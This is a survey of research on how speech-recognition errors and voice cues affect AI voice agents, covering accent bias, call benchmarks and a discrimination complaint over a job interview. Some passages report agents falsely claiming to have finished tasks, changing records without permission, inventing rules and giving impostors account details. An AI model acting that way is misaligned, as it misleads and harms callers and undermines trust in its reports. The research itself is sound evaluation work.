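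*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) provides more evidence on whether a model can repair an error without asking. The researchers gave language models questions that a recogniser had transcribed from speech with background noise. Some models answered more questions correctly than others, but recognition errors lowered accuracy by a similar amount for all of them. Sometimes a single wrong character changed a question's meaning.

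Adding a disclaimer to the prompt hardly helped. Across four models, the share of exactly correct answers changed by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points. A model that received audio directly recovered part of the loss, which suggests that the transcripts lacked information the language models could not restore.

### Subtitles and human judgement

Recognition errors can also affect how people judge a speaker. For example, some employers ask applicants to record interview answers, which a manager later watches with automatic subtitles. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested whether subtitle errors lower viewers' opinions of a speaker, and whether they do more harm to speakers with a non-standard accent.

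Researchers took one-minute clips from four TED talks by South Asian men and used AI to give each speaker an Indian-accented and an American-accented voice. Each of the 207 participants, all in the United States, watched two clips with the same accent, one with correct subtitles and one with errors. The errors came from Google Meet, the least accurate of the seven services the researchers compared, and affected about one word in three. In one clip, "Manav just be available" became "Man of just be available", and "I left my corporate job" became "I met my pocket job".

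Participants rated the speaker's clarity and knowledge, and the content of the talk, on five-point scales.

| Rating | Accent | Correct subtitles | Subtitles with errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 | 0.50 |
| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 | 0.45 |
| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 | 0.34 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 | 0.46 |

Errors lowered all four ratings, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the accents. If viewers penalise the same errors equally, any unequal harm must come from one group's subtitles containing more errors. Kadoma and colleagues draw this conclusion about speakers whose accents recognisers handle badly.

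The evidence that speakers were penalized is stronger than the evidence that both accents were penalized equally. Speaker ratings dropped by about half a point for each accent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drops runs from −0.24 to +0.24 points, so the penalty for one accent could still be almost a quarter of a point larger than for the other. The accents were also hard to tell apart. A separate group of viewers rated how American each voice sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the American version 27 and the Indian version 18.

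An earlier study by Kim and colleagues (2024) found instead that subtitle errors did not affect viewers' opinions of the speaker or the content, but that viewers responded differently to native and non-native speakers. That study compared different speakers, so their appearance and manner could have influenced the results, whereas the new experiment kept the speaker the same.

The experiment also doesn't establish how much harm a realistic difference in error rates would do. It compared perfect subtitles with very bad ones, and viewers might hardly notice a difference of five percentage points. In the four clips, Google Meet's average word error rate was almost the same for the Indian and American voices (about 31% for both), so the unequal error rates in the argument come from other studies.

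### Misheard words and voice cues in speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model takes in sound directly, so researchers cannot swap one transcript for another. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) kept the text fixed and changed the voice. They used speech software to read 120 short texts in 24 voices, which combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. Two closed models then answered a comprehension question about each text, with 11,520 trials per model.

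| Accent of the voice | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Largest gap in points | 5.7 | 4.8 |

To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly reassigned the voices to accent groups at random. Gaps this large appeared in fewer than one in a thousand reassignments.

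Both models gave the Mandarin-accented voices about 1.9 times as many wrong answers as the General American ones. Shamsaie and Modarressi note that this resembles the ratio of error rates between Black and white speakers in the 2020 audit of commercial recognisers. The resemblance is consistent with misheard words causing the wrong answers but does not establish it, since different causes can produce similar ratios.

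The audit also measured how much the replies changed with the voice:

R = change in the reply when only the voice changes / change in the reply when only the text changes

The researchers first subtracted the variation between replies to repeated renderings of the same text. R would be zero if a model's replies depended only on the text. It was 0.23 for gpt-realtime-2 and 0.19 for gemini-3.1-flash-live.

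This ratio cannot separate misheard words from reactions to a voice cue, because either can change the reply. It also counts changes in the pitch, loudness and speed of the reply, so a model could raise its ratio by speaking more slowly to some voices while giving the same answer.

The researchers checked the recordings with a recogniser and replaced any whose word error rate exceeded 5%. This makes unintelligible recordings less likely, but the audited models could still have misrecognised recordings that another recogniser transcribed correctly. All the voices also came from one Google speech program. The gap appeared in OpenAI's model too, so it is not limited to Google's models, but an unnatural rendering of Mandarin-accented English could have affected both companies' models.

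#### What a better control would need

Giving the models the same questions as text would show how many they get wrong without any sound. It would not explain the gap between accents, because a wrong answer to a recording could come from a misrecognized word or from a cue in the speaker's voice. To separate these causes, researchers could have the model transcribe each recording and compare accents only where the transcripts are correct, although a model might recognize different words when it transcribes a recording than when it answers the question.

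Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, uses a more elaborate comparison to test whether agents act on the sound of a call. Each of the 183 scenarios keeps the caller's words the same but changes the sound in a way that should change what the agent does. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, so the agent should put the disconnection on hold.

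The test scores an agent on the recording and on the exact transcript, takes the difference, and subtracts the same difference for a cascade whose language model reads only a transcript. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 acted on the sound in ways that the words alone did not explain. Systems did not always act on sounds they could recognise. Four leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked, but three of them still scheduled the disconnection.

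The scenarios cover emotions, background sounds and the caller's age, but not accents. Using the method for accents would require another control, because an audio model and a cascade's recogniser may mishear different words. Some of the audio model's recognition errors would then remain after subtracting the cascade's result, and would be wrongly counted as an effect of the voice.

#### Experiments on voice cues

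The content of a reply can indicate which cause is more likely. When models in *VIBE* suggested shopping, they directed women towards cosmetics and designer handbags and men towards electronics. Random mishearing would probably not produce this stereotyped pattern. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) controlled for the words more directly, by pairing recordings of men and women of similar age and accent saying the same thing. It also found gender differences in the models' responses, including the careers they assigned to speakers.

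In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) distinguish failed interactions, such as off-topic answers, from coherent answers that treat speakers differently. To measure failures, they compared the meaning of each answer with its question and classed the least similar quarter of each model's answers as low quality. The share of low-quality answers ranged from 15% to 33% across combinations of accent and gender. With only 40 questions per voice, that is about 6 to 13 answers, and the variation was not statistically significant.

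A failed interaction can also feel like discrimination. When a model asked a speaker to repeat a request in English, several participants who heard the reply called it rude or insulting.

Asking a model what accent it hears is a poor test of whether the accent affects its answers, because a model may respond to an accent it can't name. In the earlier voice-cloning study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, the three models identified the correct accent out of six in 19% of recordings, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

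Some tests find only a small effect. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, a Voxtral model's accuracy, averaged over male and female voices, was 80.0% for American English, 79.8% for British English and 79.0% for Indian English. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so the order of the options could matter more than the accent.

### Decisions based on correct text

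Testing models with text instead of audio reveals any inequality that arises after recognition. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models written profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile came in six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models decided whether to advance the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the case, and also gave a score.

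The researchers tested versions in which the model could decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or state that it wanted more information. Another version added instructions as long as the request to reason but didn't ask for reasoning. Each decision used a single model call and no tools ran, so the experiment tested choices an agent might make rather than a complete agent.

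Four models made 7,909 decisions. After corrections for comparing six groups and running many tests, four of the 34 combinations of model, task and method showed a consistent difference between groups of names. All four of these combinations involved hiring, and names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

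The difference in decisions could be larger. When Anthropic's Sonnet model decided directly, it advanced 50% of applicants with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates is 0.77, below the 0.80 threshold that US employment guidelines use as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratios for the other 33 combinations were not below the threshold.

Morla and colleagues found no consistent group difference in lending or triage. For these tasks, the test had about a 92% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 48% chance of detecting a moderate one. Asking the models to reason or simulate a debate did not steadily widen the differences. The models also did not request more information about some groups than about others. Such a difference would have suggested that an agent might put some callers through extra checks.

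Three of the four models came from the same company. Each group had only five names, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of a group from the effects of particular names. Names can also suggest social class or, for the Hispanic names, foreign birth.

The results show that a system can treat people unequally even when every word is correct, although the effects were mostly small. All versions of a profile used the same wording, so the results do not cover dialect, which had much larger effects than names in Törnberg's experiment. They also do not show which group a voice agent would treat worse. If a recogniser made more errors for applicants whose names a language model slightly favoured, the two effects could partly cancel out.

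## Simulated phone calls that test the whole agent

Researchers can replace a transcript or a voice to see how a recognition error changes a single answer. In a phone call, the agent can also ask for a spelling, the caller can correct a mistake, and either can give up. To test all of this together, researchers connect a simulated caller to a complete agent, then check whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

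*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) compares existing tests and lists only three that check whether the agent completes the task: τ-Voice, EVA-Bench and *τ-Elicitation* (2026). *τ-Elicitation* concentrates on getting exact values from a caller over several turns. Of the remaining tests, some check only the agent's answer or the tool call it proposes. Others check whether the agent asks for clarification, but not whether asking helps it complete the task.

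### How a simulated call works

The caller in τ-Voice is a language model with a synthetic voice. Its instructions state the reason for the call and which facts the caller does and doesn't know. In one task it plays Mei Patel, who wants to correct her address and exchange a jigsaw puzzle that is too hard for her child. She knows her name and address, but not the email address on her account.

A model writes the caller's lines one at a time, and a speech program reads them aloud. The caller and agent exchange sound in slices of a fifth of a second, so either can interrupt the other. The caller is instructed to hesitate as people do on the phone and to offer to spell a name if the agent asks for it again. The agent should ask for spellings from the start, not only after a failed lookup.

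In Patel's case, the agent passes only if the final check of the database finds all four changes: a new address on each of two orders, a new address on her profile, and the puzzle exchange.

The simulated caller receives the agent's replies as text, so it never mishears them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it is also more patient than real callers and has a perfect memory. Real callers might therefore complete fewer tasks, especially if they have to repeat themselves.

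A simulated caller can also make mistakes, such as forgetting its goal, and these would count against the agent. Bogavelli and colleagues reduce this risk in EVA-Bench by giving each caller a decision tree for the choices it may face. AI judges then check the caller's behaviour and speech, and the software repeats any call that fails the check. This happened in 12% of calls across four of the systems.

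### Accents and task completion in τ-Voice

In March 2026, Ray and colleagues published results for three speech-to-speech systems, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, on 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. With American voices and no background noise, the agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks. With accents, noise and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. Using text instead of speech, GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks.

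The researchers added each difficulty separately to the 114 shop tasks to find out which mattered most. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voices, no added difficulty | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
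| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

On average, accents reduced task completion the most, but the drop was 1 percentage point for Google's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. All three agents had the same instructions for identifying callers, so the instructions alone cannot explain these differences. xAI's agent also had the highest score over all 278 tasks, so a company that chose by overall score would have picked the agent that accents affected most.

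However, the accent condition changed more than the accent. Four of its five voices were a man from Dhaka who sounded far away, a fast-talking woman from Sichuan, a hurried Senegalese man with a French accent, and a woman from Maharashtra in India. The fifth was an American-sounding white woman in her eighties, for whom the instructions specify no accent. The distant voice could exaggerate the effect of accents, while the older woman's could dilute it. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive.

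Scores also vary by chance from run to run. With no added difficulties, OpenAI's agent completed 71% of tasks in the run shown here but averaged 67.5% over two runs.

### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Two raters identified the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. The calls came from two sets of tasks. In the first set, text models succeeded but most voice agents failed even with clear audio. In the second, most voice agents succeeded with clear audio but failed once the researchers added accents, noise and interruptions.

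| First critical error | Failed with clear audio | Failed under realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning or procedure | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total calls | 43 | 48 |

Authentication, or establishing who is calling, was the main obstacle in both sets. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, which prevented every later step. Some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

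Yet transcription errors came first in only 26 of the 91 calls, compared with 29 for errors of reasoning or procedure. The categories also overlap. Ray and colleagues count an agent's failure to ask for a spelling as a procedural error, even though asking might have corrected a misheard name. The 26 calls may therefore understate how often mishearing contributed to a failure. The second set also combined accents with noise and interruptions, so the review does not show whether accents caused the extra transcription errors in that set.

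In Mei Patel's call, she spelled her name successfully, but the agent, Google's Gemini Live, still failed the task. The agent first searched for an email address it had made up. When that search failed, it asked her to spell her name and give her zip code. It interrupted her after she had spelled "Mei" and the first letter of "Patel", then asked for the rest. She finished, and the lookup found her account one minute into the call.

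The agent then made only one of the four changes. It corrected the address on her profile, falsely told her that it had also corrected the addresses on her orders, and never exchanged the puzzle. A test that stopped at authentication would have counted this call as a success, and a caller who trusted the agent's reply would not have known her parcels were still going to the wrong address.

### Newer results on the same tasks

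Scores have risen quickly since these tests. Sierra reports that the best result on τ-Voice went from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 took the lead. The best text models complete about 85% of the tasks.

The same xAI model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, scored lower in another run. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* quotes results from the testing company Artificial Analysis: 52.1% for the xAI model, 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 and 37.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Different settings could explain some of the 15-point gap between the xAI model's two scores.

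Higher scores do not necessarily mean smaller gaps between groups. The 18-point loss was for an xAI model from December 2025, and a new test would have to compare results by accent to show whether its successor has the same weakness.

### One French accent and twelve systems

EVA-Bench, published in May 2026, lets readers compare architectures. Bogavelli and colleagues tested seven cascade systems, two hybrids and three speech-to-speech systems on 213 scenarios involving an airline, a human resources department and an IT help desk. They ran each scenario five times with the standard voice. For 90 of the scenarios, they also ran three calls with a French-accented voice.

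The table shows task completion with the standard voice over all 213 scenarios, the change with the French accent over the 90 scenarios, and whether that change was statistically significant.

| System | Type | Standard voice | Change in points | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash | Cascade | 73.6% | −0.1 | No |
| Parakeet + Gemma-4-31B | Cascade | 63.7% | −3.3 | No |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | Cascade | 60.9% | −14.4 | Yes |
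| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | Cascade | 46.5% | −12.1 | Yes |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B | Cascade | 41.7% | −12.8 | Yes |
| Ink-whisper + Haiku-4.5 | Cascade | 37.4% | −10.9 | Yes |
| Cohere + Gemma-4-26B | Cascade | 33.8% | −17.6 | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Hybrid | 67.4% | −15.2 | Yes |
| Ultravox-Realtime | Hybrid | 47.3% | −1.9 | No |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 73.9% | +4.1 | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | Speech-to-speech | 47.3% | −0.7 | No |
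| GPT-Realtime-mini | Speech-to-speech | 34.5% | −3.9 | No |

The accent reduced task completion by an average of 10 points for cascades, while none of the speech-to-speech systems lost a significant amount of accuracy. But results varied widely within each architecture. The cascade with Scribe lost almost nothing, and the hybrid built on Gemini-3-Flash lost more than every cascade except one.

Those two systems use the same language model, Gemini-3-Flash, which receives a transcript from Scribe in the cascade and the audio directly in the hybrid. A good separate recogniser may therefore protect accented callers better than direct audio input does. But the two systems also ran on different software and used different speech synthesisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the recogniser's effect.

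The two cascades with the recogniser Nova-3 lost similar amounts with the accent, 14 and 12 points. The one with GPT-5.4 completed far more tasks overall than the one with GPT-5.4-mini, so the stronger language model helped but did not remove the accent's effect.

The results come from a single French-accented voice. Bogavelli and colleagues used a different voice from the standard one because their provider did not offer the same voice in several accents, so some of the loss may be due to the speaker rather than the accent. GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 11 points with the five mixed voices in τ-Voice but lost none with the French-accented voice.

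#### Slower conversations and background noise

The accent also disrupted the timing of calls. The turn-taking score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls when an agent interrupts, leaves a long silence or doesn't answer. It was 0.12 to 0.17 lower for the five cascades with significant losses in task completion, while the speech-to-speech systems had no significant loss. Accented callers could therefore get slower or more interrupted service from some agents, even on calls that succeed.

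Café noise widened the difference between architectures. Noise alone lowered the cascades' task completion by about 10 points on average, and noise with the French accent lowered it by about 19. The accent therefore accounted for a loss of roughly 9 points when all callers had noisy lines. With both noise and the accent, the two systems with Nova-3 lost about 31 points. GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 9, a significant drop, although neither noise nor the accent alone had significantly reduced its task completion.

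### Key entities and identifying the caller

Bogavelli and colleagues measured how often each cascade's recogniser correctly recognised the many key entities in the scenarios when the standard voice was used, and compared this with the share of tasks the agent completed. Across the seven cascades, the correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Within each of the three domains, it was between 0.88 and 0.93.

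Systems that recognised fewer than 70% of key entities completed an average of 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others. Scribe and Parakeet, the two recognisers most accurate on key entities, were also used in the two cascades that the French accent barely affected. Low entity accuracy is therefore a useful warning sign when a company chooses a recogniser.

The correlation does not establish how many failures recognition caused, because it covers only seven systems, and those with better recognisers may also have had better language models. The two systems that used Nova-3 had similar entity accuracy but differed by 14 points in task completion, so the language model clearly mattered as well.

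Authentication depends on the same details. With the standard voice, cascades identified the caller in 77% of calls on average, and speech-to-speech systems did so in 88%. The next table gives each system's rate for all 1,065 calls and then for those that finished properly. The last two columns show the number of calls in which the agent went silent until the call timed out, and an estimate of how many of these silences followed a spelled name or code.

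| System | Identified, all calls | Identified, finished calls | Ended in silence | After spelling or a code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B | 60% | 73% | 300 | 42 |
| Ink-whisper + Haiku-4.5 | 65% | 86% | 395 | 67 |
| Cohere + Gemma-4-26B | 68% | 73% | 241 | 51 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 86% | 117 | 28 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | 85% | 94% | 381 | 46 |
| Parakeet + Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 88% | 27 | 13 |
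| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 90% | 28 | 19 |
| Ultravox-Realtime | 84% | 86% | 149 | 94 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (hybrid) | 92% | 94% | 112 | 52 |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 83% | 84% | 32 | 21 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 88% | 88% | 52 | 30 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 93% | 94% | 15 | 11 |

Much of the cascades' disadvantage came from agents that never answered rather than agents that misidentified callers. In finished calls, the system with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 identified as many callers as the best speech-to-speech system. Still, an agent that never answers helps the caller no more than one that can't find the account.

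Five of the cascades most often went silent after short utterances, such as "Yes, that's correct." But every architecture sometimes failed to respond to spelled content, mostly during authentication. Spelled content came before 73% of GPT-Realtime-1.5's silences, the highest share, but that was only about 11 calls. Ultravox went silent after spelled content in about 94 calls, or 9% of all its calls.

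These failures make spelling a weaker remedy for misrecognised names. Callers whose names the recogniser often gets wrong would have to spell them more often, so they would also encounter these failures more often.

#### Errors in the agent's own speech

An agent can introduce another error when it reads a code back to the caller. In EVA-Bench, GPT-Realtime-1.5 twice pronounced the facility code IXC as "IXP", and left the last digit off a ten-digit medical identifier. Other systems swapped, dropped or added letters and digits. A caller who hears a wrong letter may try to correct a detail that the agent had recorded correctly.

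Few of the agent's replies contained these errors. GPT-Realtime-1.5 spoke 99.6% of its rated turns correctly, and the lowest rate for any system was 91%. But codes and names are the details that matter most in a read-back, and a caller may have no other way to check them.

### Completing a task without following the rules

An agent can complete more tasks by skipping steps that protect the caller. An AI judge in EVA-Bench flagged at least one policy violation in 78% of calls with speech-to-speech systems and 53% of calls with cascades. Common violations included changing a record without the caller's clear permission and inventing a rule.

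The comparison favours agents that fail early, because they have fewer chances to break a rule. When Bogavelli and colleagues counted only finished calls, the rate for the cascade with Ink-whisper rose from 48% to 63%. Even so, a smaller loss from accents is not enough reason to choose a speech-to-speech system.

The researchers therefore also counted calls in which the final database was correct and the agent both followed its instructions closely enough and pronounced the important details correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks but met all three conditions in only 47% of calls.

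Its results also varied when the same scenario ran again. In 71% of scenarios it met the three conditions in at least one of five calls, but the estimated chance of meeting them in all five was 28%. Callers may therefore succeed if they phone again, but these repeated calls used the standard voice, so they don't show whether accented callers would benefit as much.

### Timing failures and speaker groups

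In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) tested a billing agent and counted a call as successful only if the agent achieved the caller's goal without a serious error in content, security or timing. Even if the agent achieved the goal, a call failed if a reply took more than three seconds or the agent repeatedly talked over the caller.

They used 30 scenarios, with clean audio, telephone-quality audio and background chatter. For 24 of the scenarios, they repeated the call with four synthetic voices: an American woman, an American man, a British woman and a British man. With the identity tests, there were 306 calls per agent. They tested 13 configurations of the agent, changing the language model, where it ran, or how long the agent waited in silence before deciding the caller had finished.

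A third of the failed calls failed only on timing. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would have passed them, raising the average score by 24 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the agent scored 66% without the timing rules and 26% with them, because most of its calls contained a slow reply. The model ran through a university gateway that added delay, so the lower score reflects that setup and not just the model.

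The next table gives the success rates for five configurations.

| Language model and waiting time | All calls | US woman | US man | UK woman | UK man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.4 seconds | 24% | 28% | 16% | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7 seconds | 39% | 41% | 32% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.1 seconds | 45% | 42% | 41% | 53% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 seconds | 36% | 42% | 33% | 27% | 41% |
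| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.7 seconds | 33% | 27% | 29% | 35% | 43% |

The largest shortfall from the reference voice was 15.3 points, between the American and British women's voices when the agent used Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen2.5-7B and the longest waiting time, the British woman's voice had the highest success rate instead.

All 13 configurations used Whisper for speech recognition, so a benchmark of Whisper alone would have given the same result for each. But the order of the groups changed with the language model and the waiting time. Some of these changes may be chance, since there were only 75 to 81 calls per group, though the American man's voice had the lowest rate in 8 of the 13 configurations.

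Every group did better when the agent waited longer before replying. Increasing the wait from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds raised the rate for the American man's voice from 16% to 41%, and the agent interrupted less. But the difference between the best- and worst-served groups stayed at 12 or 13 points, because the rate for the British woman's voice rose even more.

The voices represent only American and British English, so the test cannot measure how the agent would treat speakers with the non-native and regional accents that recognisers handle worst. It also uses only one synthetic voice per group.

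#### Wrongly refusing callers and wrongly accepting them

Baali and Raj also tested whether the agent could tell an account holder from an impostor. A separate program checked whether the caller's voice matched a stored recording and passed the result to the agent. Across the 13 configurations, the agent gave impostors account details or made a change for them 40 times, and it refused genuine customers twice.

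Each configuration received nine impostor calls, so impostors succeeded in about a third of them. These agents were too lenient, the opposite of the problem in Kovacs's call. The researchers had set the voice-matching program to accept the account holder and reject every impostor under all three audio conditions. The test therefore measures whether the agent followed the program's result, not whether voice matching works equally well for different groups.

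### Television and other background voices

Another test measured how much a second voice disrupts a call. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a September follow-up to the banking test *VAmoS Bench* (2026), reports that current agents completed 17% to 45% of its harder tasks. Across all agents, completion was 39% with clean audio and 41% with street noise, but fell to 27% with café chatter and 9% with a television in the background.

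Some agents treated the television broadcast as the caller's speech, answered it, or cancelled their own replies. An agent may recognize every word of the broadcast and still respond to the wrong speaker, so an accuracy test on single recordings would not detect this failure. Callers who can't move to a quiet room would be affected most.

The earlier VAmoS test covered complete agents in 100 scenarios, but it produced accents only by instructing its synthetic caller to use them. Its results therefore offer little evidence about accents.

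### Tests with recorded human speakers

Recorded human speech avoids the doubts about synthetic accents. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings from 12 speakers, including native English speakers and people with Korean and Russian backgrounds. Most recorded themselves on ordinary built-in microphones. The speakers received a scenario and made the request in their own words, with natural pauses, false starts and corrections.

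To complete tasks such as searching for flights or changing a delivery address, the agents had to choose the right tools and give them the right details. The tools returned prepared answers, and the researchers scored the tool calls rather than the final state of a database. GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks. A cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser completed 45%, slightly more than the speech-to-speech systems from xAI (43%) and Ultravox (41%).

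Lin and colleagues attribute the cascade's lower score to recognition errors, because they consider its language model the same as GPT-Realtime's. To confirm this, they would have had to rerun the cascade with correct transcripts.

The difference was largest when speakers corrected themselves. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of these tasks and the cascade 18%. In one recording, the speaker asked for a flight to Rome, then changed the destination to Milan. The cascade searched for Rome because Whisper had finished the transcript before the correction arrived. Gemini Live 3.1 also searched for Rome, because it started the search more than two seconds before the speaker had finished.

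Such errors could affect callers who interrupt an agent to correct a misheard name. But the recordings test only part of that situation, because the speakers were correcting their own words rather than the agent's.

The scoring may also miss some mistakes in key entities. GPT-4o judged whether the details were correct, with instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the expected value. This tolerance may be reasonable for a price, but an account number with a wrong last digit could also fall within it.

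The published results do not compare accents, and 12 speakers would be too few to do so reliably. The test also uses a single request rather than a conversation, so the speaker can't answer if the agent asks for a spelling. In April 2026, Barres, one of the τ-Voice researchers, announced μ-Bench, a dataset of 4,270 utterances from real customer calls in five locales, but it tests only transcription. Measuring whether accented callers can correct errors by spelling would require people with different accents to hold complete conversations with the same agent.

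## Complaints, deployed systems and speakers' own reports

Companies and public agencies use speech recognition in job interviews, call monitoring and telephone help lines. Speakers may have a job or a benefit payment at stake. Outsiders seldom see the recordings, transcripts or scores, so most of the evidence comes from legal filings, audits, news reports and the speakers themselves.

### A promotion refused at Intuit

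On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed discrimination claims for a deaf Native American woman, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). The woman, called D.K. in the filings, is Pawnee and speaks English with what her lawyers call a deaf accent. She had worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and in 2024 she applied to be a seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to record a video interview on a platform made by HireVue, a hiring-technology company, and later rejected her.

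The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* alleges that both companies discriminated against D.K. because of her disability and race. It describes a process much like a cascade system. A recogniser turns an applicant's recorded answers into text, a language model interprets the text, and another program scores the answers against the skills the job requires. The employer then uses the scores to decide. If the recogniser garbled D.K.'s words, every later step was based on something she hadn't said.

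The complaint contains no transcript or score from D.K.'s interview. It relies on research on other speech recognisers, including a study in which they got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It says only that AI "can be used" to transcribe answers and that D.K. "likely" received a lower score. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page from one of the organisations representing her, instead states as fact that HireVue's software cannot accurately transcribe her accent.

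| Step | Evidence in the complaint | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to transcript | Studies of other recognisers | Whether software transcribed her answers, and how well |
| Transcript to score | A general description of HireVue's products | Whether software scored her |
| Score to rejection | An automated rejection on August 13, 2024 | Whether any score influenced the decision |
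| Feedback | Quotations from an email of September 25, 2024 | Whether software or a person wrote it |
| Captions | D.K.'s account of her request and Intuit's reply | How much the missing captions affected her answers |

Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment" and that HireVue's AI played no part in the case. An Intuit spokesperson called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, any unfairness in the rejection came from something other than HireVue's AI, such as a person's judgement of the recording.

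D.K. believed that HireVue's software had written the feedback because of the email's return address and generic language. The email advised her to give more concise answers, explain tax concepts clearly and "practice active listening". Only a few of the interview questions had been about tax law, which is consistent with generic feedback but doesn't show whether software wrote it. Her own account, *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (D.K., 2025), also criticises "the people interpreting the HireVue results", so she does not blame software alone.

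Whether or not software scored the interview, recognition errors may also have affected it through the captions D.K. read. She had asked for a professional captioner, and Intuit replied that she could turn on HireVue's subtitles. According to the complaint, she found no such option and relied on the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. She had to answer the interviewer's questions as they appeared in those captions.

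#### The call-monitoring software

The complaint's most direct account of a recognition error concerns D.K.'s earlier job at Intuit, where she answered customers' questions by phone in her first year. The company used AI software to measure how closely employees followed their scripts, and her score was unexpectedly low. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was not recognising all her words because of her accent, so it wrongly reported that she was departing from the script.

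According to the complaint, her supervisors told her that nothing could be done to measure her more accurately. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to written chat. As in a failed account lookup, a uniform rule disadvantaged the person whose speech the software got wrong. Customers had given her good ratings on the phone, which suggests that people could understand speech the software misrecognized.

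The harm at the time was limited, since D.K. received a bonus every year and Intuit promoted her in 2021. Her lawyers suggest that the low score may also have counted against her in 2024, but they offer no direct evidence. The evidence for the episode is her account of what her manager told her, and Intuit denies the allegations as a whole.

#### The case in late 2026

The ACLU filed D.K.'s complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Public Justice's case page listed no outcome in November 2025, and there appears to be no public ruling, settlement or lawsuit as of early December 2026. When the complaint was filed, Intuit had given D.K. only a few documents from her personnel file. With the recording, an investigator could test the central allegation by comparing any automatic transcript with D.K.'s actual words and scoring both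 versions.

In November 2025, HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, gave a more general defence in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*, saying that the company's assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on skills relevant to the job. Even with appropriate scoring criteria, an inaccurate transcript can lead to an unfair score, and Hudy's statement includes no results by accent or disability.

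US law can apply to this kind of harm even if nobody intended it. The law firm Husch Blackwell advised in 2025, according to HR Dive, that employers remain liable when an AI tool disproportionately excludes a protected group, including when another company built the tool.

In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another vendor, Criteria, which sells hiring tests. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but it also raises the concern that AI video-interview tools perform worse for people with accents and for Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

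### The Social Security phone agent

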